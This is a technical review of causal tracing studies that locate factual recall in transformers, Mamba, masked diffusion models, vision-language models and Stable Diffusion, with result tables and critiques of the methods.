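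This expert's average gain was between 0.8 and 1.4 for questions about citizenship, countries, headquarters, places of work and administrative locations, but close to zero for musical or literary genres and for positions in a sports team. This looks more like favouring the right place name than recalling facts of every kind, though each relation had only 5 to 12 test facts.

Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. The expert that Lu and colleagues selected in this model helped less than the other expert in the pair, while the pair the router chose beat other pairs by 0.30 on average. They caution that the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the number of experts.

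### Which parts of the 2022 claim carry over?

In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the token embeddings, and "outputs" are those of MLPs or attention modules in neighbouring layers.

| Models (layers) | Noise | Restored together | Facts | Effects at the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (48) | 3σ | 1 state or 10 outputs | 1,000 | last token, about a third of the way up, mainly MLPs |
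| GPT-2 Medium (24), GPT-2 Large (36) | not stated | not stated | not stated | last token, MLPs, peak layer varies |
| GPT-J (28), GPT-NeoX (44) | 0.025 and 0.03 | 1 state or 10 outputs | up to 1,000 | last token, MLPs, with attention in the first layers |
| GPT-J (28), second trace | 3σ | 1 state or 10 outputs | 501 | the same |
| 17 GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and distilled models (12 to 48) | 3σ | not stated | 100 per model | last token, early layers, MLPs or both modules |
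| Pythia-12B (36) | 3σ, one draw | 1 state | 1 | any subject token, a broad group of earlier layers |
| EuroLLM (42) | 3σ | 1 state or 5 outputs | 308 to 2,332 per language | last token, early layers, MLPs |
| XGLM (32) | 3σ | 1 state or 4 outputs | 213 to 1,812 per language | no early MLP site |
| mT5-xl (24 in the encoder) | 3σ | 1 state or 3 outputs | 358 to 1,543 per language | first and last tokens, all encoder layers, MLPs |
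| Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B, Gemma-2-27B | adjusted to a threshold | 1 state | capital cities | subject tokens, middle layers |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base (48), Mixtral-8x7B (32) | 3σ | 1 layer's experts | 256 per model | not tested |

The depth of the effect is the most consistent feature across models. When a left-to-right model shows an effect at the subject, it appears in early or middle layers, regardless of model size or prompt language. The effect in these models is usually strongest at the last subject token, but neighbouring tokens can matter too, as in Pythia-12B and with one-token subjects. The role of the MLPs varies most. They contribute more than attention in most GPT and LLaMA models, both contribute in Qwen models, and XGLM has no early MLP site.

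These studies differ much more in the models they test than in their methods. All of them hide the subject with noise, and most measure probability. In GPT-2 XL, that combination produced a much higher MLP peak than swapping subjects did, so the MLP peaks in other GPT and LLaMA models may also be too high. The evidence about which layers matter depends less on noise, because Hochman and colleagues also placed the necessary processing in early to middle layers when they swapped subjects in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

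## Do Mamba and masked diffusion language models show it too?

Almost all the models in the previous section have separate attention and MLP modules and read from left to right. Mamba also reads from left to right but has neither attention nor MLPs. Masked diffusion language models have both modules but can read in either direction. Tracing these two newer families helps show whether the early site depends on the separate modules or on the reading order.

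In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau suspect that any network that processes text from left to right will recall facts at the end of the subject's name, whatever modules it is built from. If so, Mamba should have an early site at the last subject token, but there is no obvious reason to expect one in a model that processes text in both directions.

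### How a Mamba block differs from a transformer layer

Mamba is a recurrent network, which carries a memory of fixed size from one token to the next. Every layer is a block with two paths. The recurrent path (Conv + SSM, for convolution and state-space model) mixes the token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, updates the memory with the result, and reads a vector $s$ out of the memory. The gate path computes a vector $g$ from the current token alone. The block multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, applies an output matrix $W_o$, and adds the result to the running sum:

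$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + o_i^{(l)} \qquad\qquad o_i^{(l)} = W_o\left(s_i^{(l)} \odot g_i^{(l)}\right)$$

The recurrent path is comparable to attention because only it brings in information from other tokens. The gate resembles an MLP because it processes one token at a time. But a transformer layer adds its attention and MLP outputs to the running sum separately, whereas a Mamba block adds only the product of its two paths.

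### Tracing Mamba-2.8b

Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b, which has 2.8 billion parameters and 64 layers. The facts came from six relations, including capital cities, company headquarters and professional sports. To avoid off-distribution states, they swapped subjects instead of adding noise, for instance replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé so that the answer changed from basketball to soccer. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect. For comparison, they also traced Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size with 32 layers.

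Mamba's hidden states had both the early site, at the last subject token in early to middle layers, and the late site, at the last token of the prompt. So the early site doesn't require attention or MLPs, and in this case it can't be a by-product of noise.

The researchers then restored each part of the block in windows of ten layers. The full output $o$ had strong effects at both sites. The recurrent path had a strong effect only at the late site, like attention in GPT-2 XL. The gate had more effect at the early site than at the late one, but even there its effect was very weak. No part of the block therefore had a strong effect at the early site alone, as MLP outputs did in Pythia-2.8b. (The Pythia trace also shows that a transformer's early MLP site can survive subject swaps, at least with windows that cover almost a third of its layers.)

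The multiplication in the block may explain why neither path stands out. Write $s^*$ and $g^*$ for the corrupted values, and $\Delta s$ and $\Delta g$ for the differences between the clean and corrupted values. Then

$$s \odot g - s^* \odot g^* = \Delta s \odot g^* \;+\; s^* \odot \Delta g \;+\; \Delta s \odot \Delta g$$

Restoring the recurrent path alone supplies the first term on the right, and restoring the gate alone supplies the second. Only restoring the whole output supplies all three. If most of the information about the subject is in the last term, each path will seem unimportant on its own even though the block needs both.

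Sen Sharma and colleagues also subtract the effects of the two paths from the effect of the output. A large effect remains at the early site, which they take as confirmation that the output matrix $W_o$ has a critical role there. But $W_o$ is the same in every run, and we would expect this remainder if the two paths mainly work together.

### Severing the recurrent, gate and output paths

Sen Sharma and colleagues also adapted the severing experiment. They restored one token's hidden state after layer $l$ and held that token's $s$, $g$ or $o$ at its corrupted values in the layers above.

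Severing the output also severs the other two, because $s_i$ and $g_i$ affect the rest of the network only through $o_i$. With $o_i$ held at its corrupted values in every layer above $l$, the block can add nothing new at this token, so for every layer $k \ge l$

$$h_i^{(k)} - h_{i*}^{(k)} = h_{i,\,\text{clean}}^{(l)} - h_{i*}^{(l)}$$

The restored information stays unprocessed in the running sum. Later tokens can still receive it, because each token's vector enters the memory by a route that bypasses $s_i$ and $o_i$. Severing the recurrent path at the last subject token therefore blocks only the information that token receives from earlier ones.

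At the last subject token, severing the output, the gate or the recurrent path substantially reduced the effect of states below about layer 27 or 28. The reduction was largest for the output and smallest for the recurrent path. States therefore need further processing until a little over 40% of the way up the network, after which they keep most of their effect without it. In GPT-2 XL, the corresponding change came at about layer 18 of 48, or just under 40%.

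Severing the output unsurprisingly does the most damage, since it is like severing a transformer's MLPs and attention together, a much larger intervention than severing the MLPs alone. The paths are also harder to separate in Mamba, because a corrupted $s$ spoils the product even when $g$ is right. As in any severing test with swapped subjects, the held values may also favour the wrong answer, here soccer. The experiment shows fairly clearly in which layers the block's processing matters, but it doesn't establish that recall happens in one path.

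At the last token of the prompt, restoring a hidden state had almost no effect up to layer 46, but fully recovered the answer above that layer. Severing the output or the recurrent path at this token reduced the effect most in layers 47 to 50. The effect shifts between the two sites more abruptly than in Pythia-2.8b.

### How the subject reaches the end of the prompt

In a transformer, researchers can block the route between two tokens by setting the attention weight between them to zero. This is harder in Mamba because its convolution mixes each token into the next three before the model updates its memory. A nonlinear function follows the convolution, so researchers can't simply subtract one token's contribution. When Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to remove only the direct contribution, the model could often still use information from the token they meant to block.

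They therefore cut a token off from all later ones by replacing its input to the recurrent path with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. They used undamaged prompts for 700 facts, again in windows of ten layers. Cutting off the subject hurt the prediction in the lowest layers, where the model presumably has to join the pieces of the name, and in layers 43 to 48, where the trace also suggests that the subject's information moves to the end of the prompt. Cutting off only the last subject token hurt most around layers 20 and 21. This fits the early site, although the intervention doesn't show where the information went from there.

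Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, blocked individual routes between tokens in Mamba. They expressed the effect of Mamba's memory on each token as a table of weights between pairs of tokens, much like attention weights, and set chosen weights to zero. They tested two generations of Mamba and a related model, Falcon-Mamba, alongside GPT-2, on 672 facts that all the models predicted correctly. In every model, blocking the route from the subject to the last token in the upper-middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. Mamba's convolution may still leak some information past the block, but a leak would only make this drop smaller.

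Most of this information travels through the slowly fading parts of Mamba's memory. Blocking only the slowest-fading third of the features had about the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-fading third had almost no effect.

Mamba's last token seems to depend on the words that express the relation in the later layers, whereas GPT-2's depends on them mainly in the lowest layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that cutting off the words outside the subject did the most damage, up to 50%, in early to middle layers. The two results are compatible because their intervention cut those words off from every later token, not only the last. Information about the relation could move between neighbouring tokens in the early layers and reach the last token in later ones.

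One result from Endy and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about all such interventions. In the first-generation Mamba, blocking the last token's route to itself in the top nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They have no explanation for this. An intervention with this effect probably does more than remove one piece of information.

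Newer models often combine attention with recurrent memory. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied two of them, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They gave each model a short text, then kept only what attention had stored about it or only the recurrent memory. The models needed attention's store to look up an entry in a small dictionary from the text, and the recurrent memory to follow an instruction to answer in a certain language. When the two stores came from different texts, at least 99% of answers gave the entry from one text in the language requested by the other.

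These models were recalling information from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't locate facts learned in training. But it suggests that a hybrid model may carry a subject's identity to the end of the prompt mainly through attention, although Mamba does this with recurrence alone. A causal trace that restores the outputs of the attention and recurrent modules separately would test this.

### Tracing a model that fills in masks

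A masked diffusion language model is a transformer without the condition $j \le i$, so each token can attend to every other. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the model learns to predict the originals. To generate text, the model starts with a row of mask tokens and fills them in over several denoising steps. LLaDA-8B was trained this way from scratch, while Dream-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model.

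Masked diffusion models predict the answer at masked positions instead of at the last word of the prompt, so Park and Jo add eight masks to the end and read the probability of the answer at the first one. They use several masks to imitate normal generation, because the subject's tokens can attend to the masks and the tokens' representations may depend on how many masks there are. They trace a single pass through the network because several denoising steps would mix up the layers' contributions.

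They used the usual noise and ten-layer windows, and traced LLaMA-3-8B for comparison with LLaDA and Qwen2.5-7B for comparison with Dream. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs of early to middle layers. Qwen and Dream also had a smaller attention effect in the lowest layers.

The peaks were lower in the diffusion models. This could have been because those models gave the correct answers lower probabilities, so Park and Jo compared facts with similar clean probabilities. The table shows some of their results for the early-site peak, as a percentage of the total effect.

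| Clean probability of the answer | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76 | 19 | 66 | 41 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

The gap narrows for the facts predicted most confidently but never closes. Park and Jo conclude that the diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Another explanation is that restored states in diffusion models are more easily damaged again. In a left-to-right model, only the rest of the name can damage a restored state at the last subject token. In LLaDA, the words after the subject also take in damaged information and can pass it back. A lower peak would then be weak evidence of how widely the model spreads its recall.

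Park and Jo checked the location by setting the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero, ten layers at a time, in undamaged runs. This did the most harm in nearly the same layers where restoration helped most, with rank correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. A gradient-based measure also agreed, unlike the one that Meng and colleagues tried on GPT-2 XL. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, which smooths both curves, and any two smooth curves that are high in the lower layers and fall towards the top would correlate strongly. Still, the zeroing test confirms that the models need these MLPs.

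### Does early attention contradict the MLP result?

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, find a larger role for attention in the same two models. They hide the subject by replacing its tokens with masks. This suits diffusion models because masks appear throughout their training, and it leaves no noise level to choose. They also divide their results by the total effect, so a difference in scale can't explain any disagreement with Park and Jo.

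In Dream, restoring attention outputs at the subject recovered about 25% of the total effect in layers 0 to 5 and almost nothing from layer 6 on. Layer 0 alone could produce this pattern if Guo and colleagues used ten-layer windows, as they did for LLaDA. If each window runs from five layers below its labelled layer to four above, only the windows labelled 0 to 5 include layer 0.

For LLaDA, they did restore one layer at a time. Attention in layer 0 recovered about 23%, and no single MLP more than about 3%. But single MLPs also have little effect in GPT-2 XL, and the picture changed when Guo and colleagues restored several together:

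| Restored at LLaDA's subject tokens | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 24% |
| MLP in layer 0 | −2% |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 78% |
| MLPs in layers 0 to 8 | 92% |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 and attention in layer 0 | 94% |

So the early MLPs recover far more than early attention does, as Park and Jo found. The percentages are higher than theirs partly because Guo and colleagues restored all the subject's tokens, not one at a time. They interpret the last row as a sequence in which attention in layer 0 prepares the subject's state and the MLPs above look up the fact. But adding the layer-0 MLP helps almost as much as adding layer-0 attention, so these figures alone are weak evidence that attention has a special role. (The figures may also come from different samples of facts.)

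Better evidence comes from restricting what the subject's tokens could attend to in layer 0. When they could attend only to the words that express the relation, 84% of the attention effect remained, compared with 21% when they could attend only to one another. Guo and colleagues conclude that attention merges the relation into the subject's state. Early attention in left-to-right models is usually explained differently, as joining the pieces of a name.

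The result is odd because the relation's tokens are still plain embeddings in layer 0, and masking the subject doesn't change them. Attention copies from the same embeddings in the clean and corrupted runs, so the subject's identity can affect what is copied only through the attention weights. The restored output may therefore carry little information about the particular subject and mostly help the model respond to the relation. Restoring the same output from a prompt about another subject would show how much of the 24% depends on the fact.

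A separate test supports the claim that information about the relation enters the subject's state. Guo and colleagues used the hidden state at an entity's name in a question to search for a matching text about that entity. When they removed what the first attention layer had copied from the relation's words, the search still found the right entity every time, but it found the right one of four relations no more often than chance.

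Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) come closer to contradicting Park and Jo. In *TimeROME-DLM*, they report that the early MLP site disappears in diffusion models. They traced LLaDA through eight denoising steps, adding noise to the subject at every step and restoring one layer at a single step, and measured the gain in the answer's log-probability at later steps. Restoring hidden states had the largest effect in layers 8 to 19 at the second and third steps, while restoring MLP or attention outputs had much smaller effects.

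When only one layer is restored at a time, though, a weak MLP effect isn't evidence that the site is missing. Yao and colleagues also averaged over only eight facts. Their results across denoising steps are hard to interpret too, because only the text passes from one step to the next. Restoring a state can help at a later step only if it changes which tokens the model fills in, and restoring one at the last step can't help at all. The peak at the second and third steps may therefore show when the choice of tokens is easiest to change, rather than when the model recalls the fact.

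| | Park and Jo | Guo and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models | LLaDA, Dream and three others | LLaDA, Dream | LLaDA |
| Corruption | noise, 3σ | mask tokens | noise at every step |
| Restored layers | 1 state or 10 outputs | 1 layer, 10 layers or chosen groups | 1 layer at one step |
| Measure | share of the total effect | share of the total effect | log-probability at later steps |
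| Early MLPs | main effect | main effect when restored together | small effect one at a time |

### What is special about the last subject token?

In LLaDA, every subject token, not just the last, can contain information about the entire name and the relation after one attention layer. The early site may therefore be in the same place as in GPT-2 XL but hold different information. For example, the state at "Needle" can reflect that the prompt asks for a city, so it may already hold the answer to this particular question.

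Reading order therefore can't be the whole explanation for the peak at the last subject token. LLaDA matters most here, because Dream may have inherited the peak from Qwen. Park and Jo found the same peak in LLaDA-1.5 and DiffuLLaMA, but LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA with further training, and DiffuLLaMA started from a left-to-right LLaMA model. So the evidence against Sen Sharma and colleagues' explanation rests mainly on one model trained from scratch. Mamba still fits their explanation, since reading order could be enough to produce the peak without being necessary for it.

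The position of the peak effect also varies more in models that read text in both directions. In DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model made from GPT-2 Medium, the peak was at the first subject token. That token also had a strong effect in mT5's bidirectional encoder.

The early site can also be at the object instead of the subject. Guo and colleagues reversed the task in LLaDA by showing the object and masking the subject, as if asking which landmark is in Seattle. The object's tokens then had the strong effects in the early MLPs and in layer-0 attention, and the masked subject became important only in the top layers, where the model makes its prediction. In a model that can fill a gap anywhere, the early site seems to be at whichever name is visible. The usual prompts can't be used to test this in GPT-2 XL, because the subject always comes before the answer.

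## How is the method applied to questions about images?

Given a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", a vision-language model should answer "Seattle". The picture shows the subject, which the text refers to only as "this building". An experimenter can therefore hide the subject by corrupting the picture, the words or both, and must also choose whether to restore states at the image positions or the text positions.

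These models start with a vision encoder, a network that cuts the picture into small squares (patches) and produces a vector for each. In BLIP, each layer that processes the question also has a cross-attention module, which lets the words use information from the patch vectors. In LLaVA, a small connecting network turns the patch vectors into image tokens, which the language model processes like a long run of extra words before the question.

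### Noise on the whole picture in BLIP

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) built a causal tracing tool for BLIP. BLIP has an image encoder, a question encoder that combines the words with the picture, and an answer decoder that produces the reply. They left the question intact and corrupted all 577 vectors from the image encoder. Then they restored one hidden state at a time in the question encoder or the answer decoder, which each have 12 layers, numbered from 0.

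They multiplied the vectors by random values with a mean of 1 instead of adding noise. They tried standard deviations from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5, which made restoration neither trivial nor impossible. They traced questions about colour because BLIP answers 80% of these correctly, but only 26% of questions about locations.

On average across 200 questions, only the last layer of the question encoder had a clear effect, at every token. In the answer decoder, the effects were in layers 9 to 11. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may not use the picture until its final layers, or that these layers may override weaker contributions from earlier ones.

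The design of BLIP also favours late effects. Noise enters GPT-2 XL only once, at the embeddings, whereas the corrupted picture enters BLIP at every layer through cross-attention, so a state restored at an early layer keeps receiving corrupted information. The questions also test perception rather than memory, since the colour of an animal is visible in the picture.

### Corrupting the words instead

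*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) studies questions about images that require a remembered fact. It defines a visual constraint as the words in a question that refer to something in the picture, such as "this building" or "this director". Its method, MultimodalCausalTrace, keeps the picture unchanged and replaces the visual constraint with words that make the picture irrelevant. For example, a question about the building in a photograph of the Space Needle becomes a question about the Taj Mahal, with the same photograph. The method then restores MLP or attention outputs in the usual way.

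Their dataset, VQA-Constraints, has three parts: 5,000 general-knowledge questions from an existing collection called OK-VQA, 1,500 questions about film directors, and 1,200 adapted from prompts that Meng and colleagues had used, with a photograph in place of the subject's name. (These add up to 7,700, but Basu and colleagues give the total as 9,700.)

On all three parts, the effects in LLaVA were in the early layers, at the tokens of the visual constraint. When Basu and colleagues restored windows of three layers, both MLPs and attention modules had clear effects. When they restored one layer at a time, the early MLPs still had a clear effect in their examples, but attention had only a weak one. In a multimodal version of the small language model Phi-2, restoring a single early layer of either kind had an effect.

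Basu and colleagues contrast layers 1 to 4 in LLaVA with layers 4 to 7 in the text-only model it builds on, where tracing required windows of at least five layers. They call layers 4 to 7 middle layers, but these are only 13% to 22% of the way up a 32-layer network, lower than the peak in GPT-2 XL. The two ranges are about three layers apart, and the wider window could account for one or two layers of that difference.

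The role of the restored outputs is also unclear. LLaVA's image tokens come before the question, so corrupting the question does not change them and restoring them has no effect. The corruption affects only whether the question refers to the picture. If an early MLP output helps the model interpret "this building", restoring it would let the model use the intact photograph and answer "Seattle", even if the model recalls the city much later.

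### Does recall from a picture use the early site?

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, added noise to the image tokens and kept the question intact. They chose the amount of noise separately for each model, from one to ten standard deviations. They used gradients to estimate the effect of restoring each module output, rather than restoring each one, with 100 correct answers per model. For comparison, they traced text-only models on questions that named the subject, adding noise to the name.

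The text-only models had an early site at the name and a late site at the end of the prompt. When given images, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also had both sites, but three LLaVA models had only the late one.

Basu and colleagues found early effects at the words when they changed the words, while Venhoff and colleagues changed the picture and found no early site in LLaVA. These results don't have to conflict, because a trace can detect effects only where the corruption changed something. Together, they suggest that LLaVA's early layers help work out what the question refers to, and that recall from the picture comes later.

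Venhoff and colleagues argue that LLaVA recognises a pictured subject too late for the early MLPs that normally look up facts about it. Those MLPs can use a written name immediately, but LLaVA may not identify a pictured landmark until its middle layers. This could explain why 11 of the 14 vision-language models they tested recalled facts less reliably from pictures than from text. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, a 2025 paper, also places the promotion of factual answers fairly late, in layers 15 to 25, but infers this from what the hidden states would predict rather than from an intervention.

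To test their explanation, Venhoff and colleagues took questions that a LLaVA model had answered wrongly and its text-only counterpart had answered correctly. They inserted the text-only model's early MLP outputs for the written name into the LLaVA model. On average, this corrected 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. So the missing MLP outputs matter, but because the text-only model computed them from a written name, they may have supplied the subject's identity rather than the fact itself.

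### Replacing the picture with a matched one

LLaVA represents a picture with 576 tokens, far more than the handful in a name. Basu and colleagues added noise to all the image tokens and to the words of the visual constraint. Restoring module outputs then failed to recover the original answer, even in windows of ten layers. Each restoration left hundreds of image tokens damaged.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced noise with a second real picture, the visual equivalent of a subject swap. Ideally, the two pictures differ in one respect, such as whether a puppy or a goat is lying on the grass. They used existing collections of pictures that vary in objects and actions, object states, or facial expressions, and asked two-option questions such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" They traced BLIP and LLaVA on 500 questions per task.

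In BLIP, noise again revealed effects only in the last MLP layer, but matched pictures also revealed effects in the middle MLP layers. BLIP receives the corrupted picture at every layer in both experiments, so its design can't be the whole reason that noise reveals effects in late layers. Pictures that an image generator had altered in one respect gave much the same pattern as the real pairs.

Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that their method is supported by its finding that middle layers are important, because earlier studies of text had found the same. This argument is partly circular, since the earlier studies included causal traces made with noise. A better argument is that the vision encoder receives an ordinary picture in both runs. The usual restriction to questions the model answers correctly also excludes most of the questions about objects and actions, because BLIP gets just 16%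 of them right.

Real pairs often differ in their backgrounds too. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, therefore edit only the part of a picture that the question is about, for example by changing the colour of one object. They discarded about a tenth of the edits because these had failed or spread beyond the intended region. In LLaVA and InstructBLIP, a relative of BLIP, changing objects mainly affected layers 5 to 10, and changing attributes or relations mainly affected layers 9 to 15. The layers a trace identifies therefore depend on which property the corruption removes.

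### When does the information leave the image tokens?

Noise can give readable traces if the experimenter restores many tokens together. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) added noise to the pixels of 500 photographs and asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a certain object was present. They sorted the tokens into seven groups, including the image tokens showing the object, the words naming it, and the last token, and restored one group at one layer at a time. In both models, MLP outputs mattered first at the object's image tokens, then at the words naming it, and finally at the last token. Attention had a strong effect at the last token in the middle layers.

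*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, a 2026 paper, reports that replacing only the last token's state left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged in nine vision-language models, and attributes this to visual information being spread over many tokens. But this result must depend on the layer at which the state is replaced, because in the final layer the last token's state alone determines the answer.

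Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, measured this dependence in seven models. They blurred, darkened or added noise to pictures until the model gave wrong answers. Then, at a single layer, they restored either all the image tokens or all the text tokens after them. In the lowest layers, restoring the image tokens brought back at least 92% of the right answers, while restoring the text tokens brought back at most 3%. The pattern reversed in the highest layers they tested. The table shows the layer where each group's recovery crossed one half, with decimals obtained by interpolating between layers.

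| Model | Layers | Text tokens recover half from layer | Image tokens recover half until layer | Depth of the image limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 31% |
| Idefics3-8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 33% |
| Mistral 3.1-24B | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 40% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 48% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 55% |

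Between the two crossings, either the image tokens or the text tokens alone are enough to recover many of the answers. The two groups together cover every token that the corruption can affect, so restoring one group in a corrupted run produces the same vectors at that layer as corrupting the other group in a clean run. The image tokens are therefore necessary at a given layer exactly when the text tokens are not enough.

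The type of corruption hardly mattered here. For each model, the limits for blur, noise and low light were within 1.44 layers of one another. One likely reason is that noisy pixels are a less unusual input than noisy embeddings, since cameras produce noisy photographs and the vision encoder still processes the picture in its usual way. All three corruptions also remove visual detail without supplying a competing answer.

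### Which patches matter?

In the four models where Bhutani and colleagues examined the vision encoder, restoring 12 to 23 well-chosen tokens there recovered half as many answers as restoring all the tokens. Matching that result with randomly chosen tokens took four to fifteen times as many. Restoring a small part of the image can therefore be enough to recover an answer, though a single patch is usually not enough.

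These patches need not show the object. In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) restored single tokens in the vision encoder of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They compared the effect of restoring each token with how much its patch overlapped a box drawn around the object. The correlation was only 0.062 over 100 examples, and it stayed between −0.02 and 0.09 in six larger models, with either noise or blur.

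However, their measure of overlap divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover. A patch entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches therefore has an overlap of only 0.05. Their main example of a misplaced token has an overlap of 0.049, so it may be entirely inside the box. Several other influential tokens have no overlap, which is better evidence. But attention in the vision encoder mixes the patches, so a token outside the box may still carry information about the object.

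### Noise can bring a backup route into use

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, show that noise and matched pictures can lead to opposite conclusions. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one picture and saved the states of the question's tokens in every layer. They then inserted these states into a run with either a picture that had a different right answer or a picture of pure noise. The last token could still draw on both the picture and the inserted states. The table gives their results for natural photographs.

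| Task | Rival picture: answers that follow the text tokens | Noise picture: right answers recovered from the text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 3.3% | 81.9% |
| Relative position of two objects | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Position of one object in the picture | 89.9% | 95.8% |

When the trace uses noise, the text tokens seem to be enough for all three tasks. When it uses a rival picture, the model recognises objects almost entirely from the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the last token normally reads an object's identity directly from the image tokens, and that the text tokens serve as a backup when the picture contains no usable information. A trace with noise may therefore show a route that the model can use but usually doesn't. A trace with a rival picture shows which tokens the model relies on when the image and text tokens disagree, but both could contribute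 in an ordinary run, where they agree.

For object recognition, the image tokens kept their influence throughout the network, whereas Bhutani and colleagues found that this influence ended partway through every model. The form of the question may explain much of the difference. Bhutani and colleagues listed the possible answers in their questions, and Salazar and colleagues found that doing so shifts object recognition towards the text tokens, even when the picture and the accuracy stay the same.

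## What does it find in text-to-image models?

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a caption. Given "A house in the style of Van Gogh", Stable Diffusion starts with an array of random numbers and turns it into a picture over many denoising steps. A text encoder, which is a transformer, first converts the caption into one vector per token. At each step, a denoising network called a UNet takes the current image, in compressed form, and estimates the noise in it. The program removes some of that noise and passes the result to the next step. The UNet's down-blocks shrink the image representation, a mid-block processes it, and up-blocks enlarge it. Cross-attention layers in the UNet let each position in the image draw on the caption's vectors, which stay the same at every step.

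Image generation normally starts from random noise, which the UNet learned in training to remove. Causal tracing adds a second kind of noise to a word's embedding, and no part of the model learned to handle it. The clean, corrupted and restored runs should all start from the same random noise, or the pictures would differ for reasons unrelated to the word.

### Tracing Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Basu, Zhao and colleagues adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They added Gaussian noise to the embedding of the words that name an attribute, such as "Van Gogh" for style. They don't state how large the noise was, so we can't compare it with the three standard deviations used for GPT-2 XL.

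They divided the UNet into 70 layers: 16 self-attention layers, 16 cross-attention layers, 16 feed-forward layers and 22 residual blocks. Self-attention layers let image positions exchange information, and residual blocks combine neighbouring positions. In each restored run, they reset one layer's output to its clean values at every denoising step and generated a complete picture.

| Attribute | Captions | Example | A layer that restores it |
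|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 168 | a photo of a vase in a room | a residual block in the second down-block |
| Style | 560 | an airplane in the style of Van Gogh | the first self-attention layer |
| Colour | 560 | a blue car | a feed-forward layer in the second down-block |
| Action | 56 | a giraffe eating | the cross-attention layer in the mid-block |

They also wrote captions about viewpoint and the number of objects, but left them out of the main analysis because Stable Diffusion often gets these attributes wrong even without noise.

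A picture has no single right answer whose probability one could read off, so Basu and colleagues used CLIP-Score. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The score for picture $x$ and caption $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{CLIP-Score}(x,c) = \frac{E_{\text{image}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{text}}(c)}{|E_{\text{image}}(x)|\,|E_{\text{text}}(c)|}$$

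They define the indirect effect as the absolute difference between the scores of the restored and corrupted pictures. The corrupted picture is the same for every layer, so they drop its score and use the restored picture's score alone. This can rank the layers for one caption, but it doesn't show how much of the lost match came back. S and colleagues avoid this problem in their traces of CLIP's vision encoder by dividing by the total effect.

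To decide which layers count as causal, Basu and colleagues had people judge restored pictures for ten captions per attribute. Among the layers that worked for all ten, they used the lowest average CLIP-Score as the threshold for the full set of captions. The threshold has to separate scores that are close together. In a later test, pictures of the wrong person scored about 0.22 against the right person's name, and pictures meant to show the right person scored about 0.29.

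### Many UNet layers can restore the picture

Layers throughout the UNet passed the threshold, most densely in the up-blocks, and which layers passed differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, and the mid-block's cross-attention layer restored only actions. Basu and colleagues contrast this spread across layers with language models, where they take knowledge to be in a few neighbouring layers, as in the middle-layer MLP result for GPT-2 XL.

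The contrast is weaker than it looks, partly because the restored units differ. The GPT-2 XL experiments restore a vector at one token, whereas Basu and colleagues restored a UNet layer's output at every position of the image. Restoring the hidden states of all tokens at any one layer of GPT-2 XL would bring the answer back in full, whichever layer had retrieved the fact. The UNet is a less extreme case because corrupted caption vectors keep entering through later cross-attention layers, but a restored layer may still just be passing on a picture that other layers produced.

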